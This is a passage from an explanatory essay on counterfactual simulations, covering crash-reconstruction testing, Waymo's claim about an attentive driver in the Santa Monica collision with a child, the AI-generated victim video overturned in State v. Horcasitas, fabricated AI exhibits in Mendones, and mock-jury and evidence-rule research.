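Kirfel and colleagues suggest testing the reconstruction on evidence the system has not used. Suppose five cameras caught the collision. Developers could build the model from four of them, predict what the fifth should show, and compare the prediction with the real footage. They would repeat the test, leaving out a different camera each time. They could also give the system only the first part of a video and see how well it predicts the rest, or check the reconstruction against skid marks, debris and GPS logs.

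Such tests should catch a badly wrong speed. A car travels about 18 metres per second at 40 mph and about 13 at 30 mph, so a reconstruction that used one speed instead of the other would soon put the car in the wrong place.

No camera filmed the car at 25 mph, however, and a reconstruction can match all the footage without establishing what would have happened at that speed. If the driver never braked, nothing in the footage depends on how well the tyres could have gripped the road, so reconstructions with good and poor grip would both match it. But grip matters in a simulation where the driver is travelling at 25 mph and brakes 12 metres from the pedestrian. With good grip, the car slows by 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²) and stops after about 9 metres. With poor grip, it slows by only 4 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 12 mph.

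An investigator can settle that question by braking hard in a similar car on the same road in similar weather, whereas Karin had no equivalent test for job B. But no road test will show how soon this driver would have reacted if he had been looking up, or whether the pedestrian would still have stepped out in front of a slower car. Predicting the rest of a video does not help either, because the video shows only what these two people did at the car's actual speed.

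The remedy in *Counterfactual World Models* worked best over short periods in which the action and the hidden disturbance did not affect each other much. The last second before a collision often meets these conditions. For example, a child who has already run into the road will probably keep going whoever is driving. The earlier a simulation starts, the more time the people in it have to respond to each other, which makes the real footage weaker evidence of what they would have done.

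### How much slower, and from when

Kirfel and colleagues point out that the condition "if the driver had not been speeding" leaves two details of the simulation open. The car could travel exactly at the speed limit or below it, and it could slow down just before the crash or much earlier.

One answer they consider is to make the smallest change that satisfies the condition. The car would then travel exactly at the limit, and only from the point where the limit begins. Where there is no clear limit, the system could use a "normal" speed, which combines how fast people usually drive with how fast they are supposed to drive. It could also run several versions, with the car going 5, 10 and 15 mph slower, and report the range of outcomes.

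The point at which the simulated driver starts obeying the speed limit can decide the result for reasons that have little to do with safe driving. Suppose a 25 mph limit began 200 metres before the crossing and the driver did 40 mph the whole way. At 25 mph he would have arrived 6.7 seconds later, when the pedestrian was probably already on the far pavement, and the simulation would show no collision. It might also show none if he drove at 60 mph and passed before she stepped out. If he slowed to 25 mph only for the last 30 metres, he would arrive one second later. A pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace would then be about 1.4 metres further on, which might or might not be enough to avoid a collision.

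It is better to ask whether a change would make collisions rarer over many similar journeys. Driving at 25 mph instead of 40 would, because the driver needs much less room to stop. Arriving 6.7 seconds later wouldn't help, since someone else could be crossing by then. This intervention question is easier to answer from data than a counterfactual about one crash, and it separates the danger of speeding from chance differences in timing.

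### Limits on what a simulation may show

A simulator can make a pedestrian do almost anything, so someone who wants to blame her could always find a simulation in which she avoids the accident. Kirfel and colleagues want the simulated behaviour to be reasonable for the person and the place, allowing for impaired sight or mobility, ordinary human reaction times and local road customs. It would be unreasonable to expect a pedestrian to predict exactly where a speeding car will go. A simulation in which a driver swerves across a double yellow line would need explicit justification, even if the swerve would have saved a life.

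They also recommend depicting people differently in the reconstruction and the counterfactual. If a teenager crossed the road while looking at a phone, the reconstruction should show that. But if the same realistic figure appears in the counterfactual, the system might add other careless behaviour that it associates with teenagers. The counterfactual should therefore use generic, featureless avatars, with any clothes and hairstyles simple enough not to suggest age, gender or culture. A moving symbol would be enough when only a person's path matters.

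Viewers would see several simulations in order of likelihood, each labelled with its uncertainty. Simulations that change the outcome should alter as little as possible, and they should differ from one another so that viewers see more than one explanation. This would make it harder to show only the worst of ten runs. But "as little as possible" raises the same difficulty as it did with Karin's loan. Slowing the driver by 5 mph and making the pedestrian wait half a second are both small changes, and no law of physics determines which is smaller, yet the choice between them affects whether viewers focus on the driver's fault or the pedestrian's.

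The accuracy of the labels would also depend on the assumptions behind them. Engineers can estimate the uncertainty in a braking distance from tests, but they would need data on how people behave at similar crossings to estimate how likely the pedestrian was to wait. Kirfel and colleagues propose these limits but did not test them on viewers.

Police in Tokyo plan to use part of this technology. According to Popular Science, which cites a report in *The Japan Times*, they are developing a system that combines security footage with 3D data from mapping vehicles. Investigators could measure speeds and distances on a screen and replay an accident from above or from the viewpoint of a driver or pedestrian. The police plan to begin testing the system in June 2027 and may put it into full use in January 2028.

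The published plan covers reconstruction rather than counterfactuals, but reconstruction already requires some guessing. Centrum.cz's *Tokijská policie chce nehody rekonstruovat pomocí AI a 3D simulace* points out that blind spots, low resolution and hidden objects may force the system to estimate what it cannot measure. A simulated view through the driver's eyes could look like a recording even though no camera was there. If it showed a pedestrian in plain sight who was really hidden behind a van, the driver would look more careless than he was.

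Courts have rules about when jurors may see a simulation, but a company can publicize a simulation's result at any time.

### Waymo's simulated drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has used counterfactual simulations for years, and not always to its own advantage. The safety data it published in 2020 included simulated collisions as well as real ones. On some trips a human safety driver had taken control, and Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not. The company acknowledged that such simulations "predict what could have occurred".

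Waymo later published simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. This kind of study can show that a company's software would have avoided a crash that happened to somebody else, but it is weak evidence about which driver is safer overall. Suppose human drivers crash in ten of 1,000 dangerous situations, and the software would have crashed in ten different ones. If engineers reconstruct only the human crashes, the software avoids all ten and looks perfect. The human drivers would look just as good in a study of the software's ten crashes. Even a perfectly accurate simulator would give this misleading result, because engineers choose the crashes before they run it.

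The company also needed a standard for judging its own cars when they faced a crash. Waymo (2022) announced two peer-reviewed papers on comparing automated cars with human drivers, one of which presents a method for modelling how quickly an attentive driver responds when a crash is imminent.

This standard is demanding in one way, since many real drivers are looking at their phones. But the method models only how a driver responds to an emergency, and a driver can also prevent one by slowing down earlier. A company that uses the model therefore has to assume separately how fast the attentive driver was going when the emergency began.

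### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the NTSB, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it, and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

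Within days, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called this reduction in impact speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its software.

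The difference matters because a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. But "would have" is a stronger claim than the "could have" of 2020, and the company making it benefits from the comparison. The claim is also what Kirfel and colleagues call a downward counterfactual, in which the alternative turns out worse than what happened. They warn that a defendant can use one to make their own behaviour look better, and they want such comparisons to meet standards of reasonableness and fairness.

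### What the attentive driver was doing before

Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" leaves open which conditions the simulated human driver shared with the car. If that driver was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared, the comparison measures only how quickly each reacted and how hard each braked.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Its figures for braking and delay are invented and do not come from Waymo's model. Let *v* be the driver's speed when the girl appears, *d* the distance to the point of contact, *t* the delay before braking, and *a* the rate at which the car then slows. If the driver starts braking but cannot stop in time, the speed at contact is given by

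*v*<sub>contact</sub>² = *v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)

Suppose the driver takes 0.8 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s². At 17 mph, the car travels about 6.1 metres before the brakes take effect. If the girl is 7.4 metres away, 1.3 metres remain, and the car hits her at 14 mph. At 12 mph, the car travels 4.3 metres before braking and another 2.1 metres while braking, and stops a metre short of her.

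| Speed when the girl appears | Delay before braking | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.8 seconds | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.0 second | 17 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.8 seconds | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 6 mph |
| 14 mph | 0.8 seconds | 5 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.8 seconds | no contact |

The distance of 7.4 metres was chosen to reproduce Waymo's 14 mph, so the table cannot confirm that figure. It does show that the figure is sensitive to the driver's reaction time. With a delay of one second, the driver hits the girl without braking at all. Reaction times vary even among attentive people, so a fuller account would report a range of outcomes instead of a single number.

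In this example, cutting the delay by 0.3 seconds reduces the speed at contact from 14 to 6 mph. Driving 3 mph slower reduces it slightly more. A human driver with ordinary reactions who had slowed to 14 mph would have done about as well as the Waymo, and one who had slowed to 12 mph would not have hit the girl.

The choice of baseline can also favour Waymo. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, and a driver at that speed would have hit the girl without slowing down. So, with the same physics, "an attentive human driver" could mean someone who hits her at 25 mph or someone who doesn't hit her at all.

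Waymo could also have compared its car with the same car going more slowly, without inventing any figures. When a car brakes at a steady rate, the distance it covers while slowing is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225. The slower car would also have travelled less far before the brakes took effect. So if the Waymo had been going 15 mph and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, whatever its delay and braking rate were. The same is true of any speed below about 15.9 mph.

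This result depends on Waymo's own figures for the two speeds and assumes that the girl would have run the same way. It does not show that the car should have been driving at 15 mph, but Waymo could have programmed its cars to drive a little more slowly past a queue of vehicles outside a school.

### Critics and defenders

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this objection within days. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argued that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the confusion of the school drop-off, or by taking another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. If quick reactions were most of what made a driver safe, young drivers should have the better records.

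Koopman's careful driver is also an assumption. Anyone who knows how a crash ended can work backwards to a speed that would have prevented it, then call that speed reasonable. If the girl had appeared two metres closer, 12 mph would have been too fast as well. Researchers could limit this problem by basing the comparison on how people actually drive. They could measure how fast drivers pass the queue on 24th Street at half past eight on school days, and report the outcome for the typical driver and for the most careful tenth. Those measurements might favour Waymo. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher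 speed.

There is some dispute about the car's own speed. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, but it does not follow from the published facts. If the car braked at 7 m/s², it started braking about 3.6 metres before contact, 8.6 metres past the end of the zone. A car leaving the zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at about 0.75 m/s². The car's recorded speeds would show whether it was over the limit in the zone.

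Others judged the collision by what they already thought of robotaxis. The Teamsters union, which says robotaxis threaten its members' jobs, demanded that California suspend Waymo's permit, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. Leonora Camner, a local parent who campaigns for safer streets, said after the crash that distracted and speeding human drivers were the most persistent threat to children. She thought more Waymo cars, along with better street design, would make the city safer.

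Camner's claim is about what happens on average, and so is much of Waymo's wider defence. In written testimony to the US Senate in February, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had been involved in a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers covering the same distance in the same conditions. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reported the figure, which comes from Waymo itself. If it is right, it is better evidence for allowing robotaxis than any simulation of a single crash, because it is based on actual injuries. But it cannot show whether a human driver would have hit this girl, and a fleet with an excellent average record could still drive too fast outside schools.

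The choice of which crashes to simulate also matters. A few months earlier, a Waymo had run over and killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the cat had been under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to lure the cat out. Critics said that a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. This is also a counterfactual about an attentive driver, but it counts against the software. If a company publishes such comparisons only when they favor its cars, the collection will mislead even if each comparison is accurate. A rule requiring the same comparison after every collision with a person or animal would prevent this.

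### What outsiders can check

Waymo's claim is easier to check than an account of Karin's life in job B, because most of what determined the result is on record. To repeat the calculation, another engineer would need the car's position and speed over the last few seconds, the moment the girl became visible, and the starting speed, delay and braking rate that Waymo gave its simulated driver.

The company did not provide these with its announcement. A news report quoted by Boing Boing noted that Waymo "did not release a specific analysis of this crash." The words "peer-reviewed model" in Waymo's statement linked to the 2022 announcement. Peer reviewers of those papers could assess the general method, but they could not have checked its application to a collision that happened more than three years later.

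Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could help show what a careful driver would have known. Waymo described a pedestrian who suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, which makes the danger sound hard to foresee. The NTSB described a queue of cars outside a school, with a child getting out of one of them. Both descriptions can be accurate, but an attentive driver would have more reason to slow down in the scene the NTSB described. With the underlying data, critics could also run Waymo's model with a slower driver and publish the result next to the company's.

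NHTSA opened its own investigation on January 28. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near the school at drop-off time with young pedestrians nearby. The agency also expects to look at how Waymo's software is meant to behave around schools and whether it keeps to posted speed limits. These questions concern the seconds before the girl appeared, so they can't be answered by showing that the car reacted to her faster than a human driver would have.

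In its investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had driven through a school zone and how often each had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. Those counts would help show whether one injured child is a small or large number for that much driving near schools. The space for the answer appears to be blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

As of early September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the crash. Its preliminary account gives no speed at contact, so even the "under 6 mph" figure comes from Waymo. Unlike the 14 mph, that figure describes something that happened, and investigators can check it against footage from the school's camera and the car.

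## Simulations shown to courts and jurors

In May 2025, a sentencing judge in Arizona heard an AI-generated version of what a dead man would have said to the person who killed him. Unlike a car's speed, what he would have said cannot be settled with footage. On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Horcasitas* that the statement had made the sentencing unfair.

### How the family made the video

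In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a stoplight in a Phoenix suburb. Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, had got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's vehicle, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The case went to trial twice, because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone the first time. The second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

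Before a US judge passes sentence, the victim or the victim's family can usually give a victim impact statement describing the harm the crime did. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, collected 48 of these from people who had known him, including a schoolteacher and soldiers he had served with, but she got stuck writing her own. She told Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, that she had not forgiven Horcasitas and did not want to say she had, but was sure her brother would have forgiven him. She decided to write what her brother would have said and have an AI version of him say it.

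Her husband and a business partner made the video in a few days, using a recording of Pelkey about four and a half minutes long, the photograph from his funeral and Wales's script. They combined several programs because none could do the whole job. They removed the sunglasses from his hat and trimmed his beard, which had been causing technical trouble. They also worked hard on his laugh, because most recordings of it were full of background noise.

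Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had written these words herself. The AI tools therefore produced only a guess at how Pelkey would have looked and sounded while saying them, and no evidence that he would have said them. A better video generator would have made the video more convincing, but it would not have made Pelkey any more likely to have expressed this forgiveness.

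### What the sentencing judge said

The video came last, after nine relatives and friends had spoken. The AI figure first explained that it was a version of Pelkey recreated with his picture and voice. It thanked the people who had come and told Horcasitas that the two of them could probably have been friends in another life. It said it believed in forgiveness and ended by saying it was going fishing.

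The sentencing judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He told the family that although they had demanded the maximum sentence, they had let Pelkey speak "from his heart, as you saw it", and that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. He said he felt the video was genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched what he had heard about his character that day.

Lang then gave Horcasitas ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, ten and a half years was the standard term for the offence. It was also the longest available, because prosecutors had not alleged anything that would justify more.

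Lang gave the longest possible sentence, ten and a half years, even though the video's message was one of forgiveness. The video may have made Pelkey so vivid and likeable that killing him seemed worse, or Lang may have already decided on the sentence after listening to the nine people before it. The video cannot have shortened the sentence, because Lang could not have given more without it. If he would never have gone below the seven years the defence wanted, the video added between zero and three and a half years, and his remarks do not narrow that range much.

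### The appeal

Horcasitas's appeal was harder because his trial lawyer had not objected to the video. An appeal court normally looks for any mistake that mattered, but when nobody objected at the time, Arizona's courts look only for *fundamental error*. The defendant has to show that the mistake went to the foundation of his case, took away a right essential to his defence, or was so serious that he could not have had a fair hearing. For either of the first two, he also has to show that the mistake harmed him.

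His appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and seemed authentic in a way that the same words would not have if a relative had read them out. She also said that the video did not disclose who wrote the script, that no evidence established that the script matched Pelkey's views, and that her client had no real chance to rebut it. The family's lawyers said that Arizona law does not require victims to reveal in advance what they plan to present, and the prosecutors' office said that it had not known what form the family's statements would take. Reller's point about rebuttal is still hard to answer, because even with a month's notice the defence could not have questioned Pelkey about whether he forgave anyone.

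The state replied that Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It added that the script was consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read in court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state also argued that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing. Prosecutors also claimed that Lang had not considered the video when he chose the sentence.

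The three appeal judges upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. They objected to the synthetic part of the family's video, not to the real footage of Pelkey. They compared the synthetic part with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a case decided by the Arizona Supreme Court in 2013, that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The Supreme Court thought those photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded something that had happened. The video of Pelkey, the appeal judges wrote, "does not reflect actual events" and came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

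They could not tell precisely how the video had affected Lang's decision, but said there was "no question it played a role", and pointed to his praise for it and his remarks about forgiveness. Wales disputes this. She told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, and that a soundbite misrepresents him. Bot Mutiny notes that the extract of his remarks in the ruling refers to the video several times.

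Lang's remarks are good evidence that he noticed and liked the video, but weak evidence that it changed the sentence. A judge who has just watched a family's tribute to a dead man has reasons to praise it whatever sentence he plans to impose. The appeal court had to decide only whether considering the video had made the procedure unfair, not how many years Horcasitas would have received without it.

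A new hearing would be the closest thing to repeating the first one without the video, since Wales expects the same judge and most of the same speakers. It would still be a poor test of the video's effect, for the same reason that it was pointless for Karin to take job B two years late. Lang has seen the video and has read, or will read, three appeal judges' criticism of him for relying on it. If he imposed ten and a half years again, that would not prove that the video had no effect the first time, and a shorter sentence could be a response to the criticism. The hearing may also never happen. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court by the end of October 2026.

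### Why saying it was AI did not help

The video opened with a statement that the speaker was an AI recreation, the kind of label that is usually the first suggestion for dealing with AI-generated media. Nobody in the courtroom thought that Pelkey was alive or had recorded a message before he died.

The appeal judges did not think this was enough. The AI figure had also told the court that the video truly represented who Pelkey was, and they wrote of that claim, "No disclaimer could cure that error." In their view, the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and what he himself thought. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, describes the problem as one of attribution, because the video presented the sister's words as coming directly from her brother.

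Lang's remarks show how this can happen to someone who has understood the label. When he said that the family had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", he plainly knew that the speech was the family's idea. But at the same hearing he spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", as if Pelkey himself had forgiven Horcasitas.

A judge who sees a "made with AI" label knows that the video is not a recording, but Lang needed to know who was claiming that Pelkey would have forgiven his killer and what the claim was based on. The caption "Stacey Wales wrote these words, and she is guessing" would have given him more of that information. It might not have satisfied the appeal court, which objected to the first-person performance as well as the wording, and no experiment has compared judges who saw the video with such a caption to judges who saw it without one. The ruling gives reason to doubt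 that labels are sufficient, but it is a legal conclusion drawn from one judge's behaviour, so it can't show how often they fail.

Wales did not fabricate anything, in the sense that her own evidence supported what she presented. She had known her brother all his life, his motto was to love God and love others, and she believed every word of the script. The video added framing. She told Gault that "Chris's sentiment does not change" and that she is ready to read the same script aloud at a new hearing, which the appeal court's objection does not prevent.

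The sister's guess is too unreliable for a court when an AI figure speaks it. The best reason to accept it when she reads it herself is that the two performances are evidence for different things. When Wales reads the script, the court learns what she believes about her brother, and she is the best possible witness to that. Lang could give her belief whatever weight he liked, knowing that a grieving sister held it. When the AI figure speaks, the court appears to learn what Pelkey believes, although there is no witness to his beliefs.

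It is also unclear which path not taken the video was supposed to show. If Pelkey had survived the shooting, there would have been no manslaughter to sentence, and he might have felt differently about forgiveness while recovering from a bullet wound. The video depicts someone who knows he was killed and has had more than three years to come to terms with it. Evidence about Pelkey's life cannot establish what that person would say, although Wales's account of his character makes some answers more plausible than others.

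### What the family and the experts thought

Wales has been open about wanting to influence the sentence. She told KJZZ that when the appeal court called the video too emotional, her reaction was "good. That was the point." She also asked Gault whether anyone leaves a cinema complaining that a film was too powerful. The family had about two hours to convey 37 years of a man's life to somebody who had never met him, and she thinks victims' families should have every opportunity to do that.

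Her argument has merit, because victim impact statements are meant to move the judge, and the nine people who spoke before the video were trying to do the same. She also hid her emotions through two trials to avoid influencing the jury, and made the video only after the guilty verdict. She finds it unfair that a convicted man's rights count for so much when her brother seems to have so few. Making the video helped her too, and afterwards she could look at photographs of him again.

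But the person who made this simulation wanted it to sway the sentencing judge, and no one in the courtroom could check it. Her good faith protected the court from some abuses, and she has warned anyone who copies the idea against selfish motives. In another family, someone who stands to inherit, or who wants a longer sentence than the victim would have wanted, could use the same tools to make an equally lifelike simulation.

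When the video first became news, Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in legal cases, told Kim that she saw no major legal or ethical problem with it. She expected its effect to be limited because the audience was a judge rather than a jury and the video was not formally evidence. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called statements that honestly try to represent a dead victim probably the least objectionable use of AI to create false videos. The appeal court's ruling casts more doubt on Grossman's reason than on Marchant's, because three appeal judges concluded that the video had swayed Lang even though he was a judge and had been told exactly what he was watching.

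### Fabrication in *Mendones*

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a 2025 California case, the plaintiffs submitted video and audio testimony and screenshots of messages without disclosing that AI had produced any of it. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the court became suspicious because the person in the videos had an unexpressive face and an odd rhythm of speech. It ordered the plaintiffs to hand over the files' metadata, which records when and how a device made them, and told the people who had taken or appeared in the pictures to come to court. The metadata did not match the images. The court found that AI had generated at least two of the exhibits and dismissed the case.

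The court said it lacked the time, money and technical skill to establish whether the other exhibits were authentic. A more careful forger with a newer video generator might therefore have won.

Even so, investigation could resolve a case like *Mendones*. The exhibits purported to record real events and real people, so the court could look for the device, the file history and the witness. Those checks would not have helped in *Horcasitas*. The video of Pelkey was identified as synthetic in its first sentence. An expert or a detection tool could have confirmed this, but neither could have determined whether the counterfactual was right and Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas.

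### Experiments with mock jurors

Real cases cannot show how much a simulation changes a verdict, because each has only one verdict. Psychologists have instead shown different versions of an invented trial to different groups of people. Most of this work is older than AI-generated video and used ordinary computer animation.

In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997), Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn presented participants with a trial over a man who fell to his death from a building. The plaintiff said he slipped, and the defence said he jumped. His body lay 5 to 10 feet from the building in one version of the trial and 20 to 25 feet in the other. Some participants only heard testimony about the distance, while others also saw an animation.

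The distance matters because someone who slips has little speed away from the wall. If he fell 20 metres, a height chosen only for illustration, he was in the air for about two seconds. Landing 5 to 10 feet out would then have required a horizontal speed of about 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second, no faster than a walk, while landing 20 to 25 feet out would have required 3 to 4 metres per second, which means a running jump. Few jurors would do this calculation, and they could easily overlook a number read out in court.

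In Kassin and Dunn's study, participants who saw a neutral animation of a man's fall from a building gave verdicts that fitted the physical evidence better than participants who only heard testimony. But when each side used animation to show its own theory of the fall, participants more often reached conclusions that the physical evidence contradicted. The animation of the man slipping looked convincing even when his body lay too far from the building for him to have slipped. Kassin and Dunn concluded that animation has more impact than spoken testimony, and that whether the impact is good or bad depends on what the animation depicts.

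The participants in the second situation could have noticed the error, because the evidence included the distance. That makes the result more troubling for counterfactual simulations, where the judge often has no such measurement to check the simulation against.

Animation can also distort how people judge what somebody should have foreseen. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) compared computer animations of traffic accidents with text descriptions. Some participants estimated the chance of a collision without knowing that one would occur. Others learned of the collision and then estimated how likely it had seemed beforehand. Hindsight bias was larger with animation than with text.

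One finding went the other way. Participants who didn't know the outcome and watched the vehicles until just before the crash thought a collision *more* likely than did participants who knew it had happened. Roese and colleagues linked this reversal to the strong impression viewers get of where a moving object is heading. So whoever makes an animation can change viewers' judgments by choosing where it stops.

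Whether jurors should use hindsight depends on the question they are deciding. In a trial about a road accident, they ought to use everything they have since learned about where the pedestrian was walking to judge whether a slower driver would have missed her, but they have to disregard it when judging whether the driver was careless. Jurors could easily use a single animation for both questions, and it would help with the first while making the second harder.

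Other results suggest that animation often makes no difference. In *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) found that animation affected verdicts about a plane crash but not about a car crash. One plausible explanation is that most people have been in enough cars to picture a collision, whereas few can imagine what happens in a failing aircraft. If that is right, simulations will have most influence where jurors are least able to notice errors in them, so Karin would resist a misleading film about life at an insurer but believe one about a small engineering firm.

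In *Bringing the Jury to the Scene of the Crime*, Reichherzer, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) had 30 people examine a staged hit-and-run, half of them through photographs and half by walking around a reconstruction in virtual reality. The virtual-reality group remembered better where things had been. Nearly all of them also chose the same verdict, while the photograph group split almost evenly. A group can agree because everyone has understood the scene or because everyone has received the same impression from it, so agreement alone does not show that virtual reality improved their judgment. The study was also too small to show how large the effect is.

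Newsday reports that a Florida judge hearing a real case wore a headset to watch a simulation from the viewpoint of a man who had waved a loaded gun at wedding guests and said that he was defending himself. The judge rejected the claim of self-defence, so seeing events from a defendant's viewpoint does not necessarily lead someone to agree with him. But one case proves little about simulations in general, especially as nobody knows how confident the judge would have been without the simulation.

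None of these experiments used AI-generated video or showed participants a dead person speaking. They mostly tested students or volunteers who decided alone, with no real defendant. They support the modest conclusion that a moving picture can override better evidence the viewer has also received, in some cases but not others.

### Illustration or evidence

American courts try to control the use of simulations by asking what each one is for. An *illustrative aid* helps jurors understand other evidence. A pathologist who has testified that a bullet entered from the left might use an animation to show the angle. The animation proves nothing by itself, and the pathologist has to confirm that it matches the testimony. A *substantive* simulation is itself evidence. If an engineer enters skid marks and vehicle weights into a program, and the program calculates that the car was doing 50 mph, the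 party relying on that figure has to show that the program and its inputs are reliable.

Suppose Karin sued the company behind her adviser, claiming that careless advice had kept her from a better career. An economist could testify about average pay at small engineering firms and show a chart. If her lawyer instead played a simulated film of her thriving in job B and asked the jury to infer from it that she would have thrived, the lawyer would be using the film as expert testimony.

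Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids in federal courts. A judge may allow an aid if the danger that it will mislead or unfairly prejudice the jury does not substantially outweigh its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors normally may not have it during deliberations. A simulation that an expert offers as evidence falls under Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

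The Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), when it approved a prosecution animation of a shooting. The trial judge had told jurors that the animation only illustrated what experts had said. The animation had no sound or facial expressions, and its figures did not move in a lifelike way. Kirfel and colleagues recommend a similar approach for crash simulations, using featureless figures. Pelkey's video, by contrast, had sound, facial expressions and lifelike movement.

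The distinction is less clear to jurors in practice than it is in theory. Each of Kassin and Dunn's partisan animations could have qualified as an illustration of one side's theory, yet people believed the animations over the measurements. An instruction to treat an animation only as an illustration is a kind of disclaimer, and it has the same weakness that the Arizona court found in the disclaimer on Pelkey's video.

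Simulations of paths not taken also strain the rules in another way. A witness to a crash can confirm that an animation looks like what happened, but nobody saw what would have happened if the driver had been going more slowly. An expert can confirm only that an animation of that scenario matches the expert's own calculation. The animation is therefore only as reliable as that calculation, even if the lawyers call it an illustration.

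Rule 702 applies to witnesses, but software can now produce an answer without one. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated output that a party offers without an expert, if the output would have to meet Rule 702 had a person testified to it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule was not in force in October 2026 and could not take effect before December 2027, even if every later body approved it.

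The proposed rule would be most useful for simulations such as those of road crashes, where an opponent could demand braking tests and the assumed reaction time. It would be easier to evade where a company can point to an excellent forecasting record, because two simulators with identical records can disagree completely about what would have happened to one person. A trial judge would have to ask for evidence about the counterfactual itself, which the rule does not explicitly require. The rule could also do harm if parties took it as permission to leave out an expert whom the other side could have cross-examined.

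Neither rule would have kept the video of Pelkey out of court. *Horcasitas* was a state case, and even in federal court the rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing, where judges may hear almost anything that due process allows.

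## How far AI-made material moves people

The mock-jury experiments mostly used ordinary computer animation. Researchers have since measured how much AI-made material changes people's minds, sometimes with tens of thousands of participants. Most of these newer experiments concern arguments or altered records of real events, so they provide only indirect evidence about simulated alternatives.

A gloomy account of job B could make Karin believe that the job would probably have gone badly, make her feel relieved that she turned it down, or raise the rating she gives the adviser. One effect can occur without the others. The account might upset her without convincing her, or she might believe it and still mark the adviser down for a careless answer.

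### AI against debaters and canvassers

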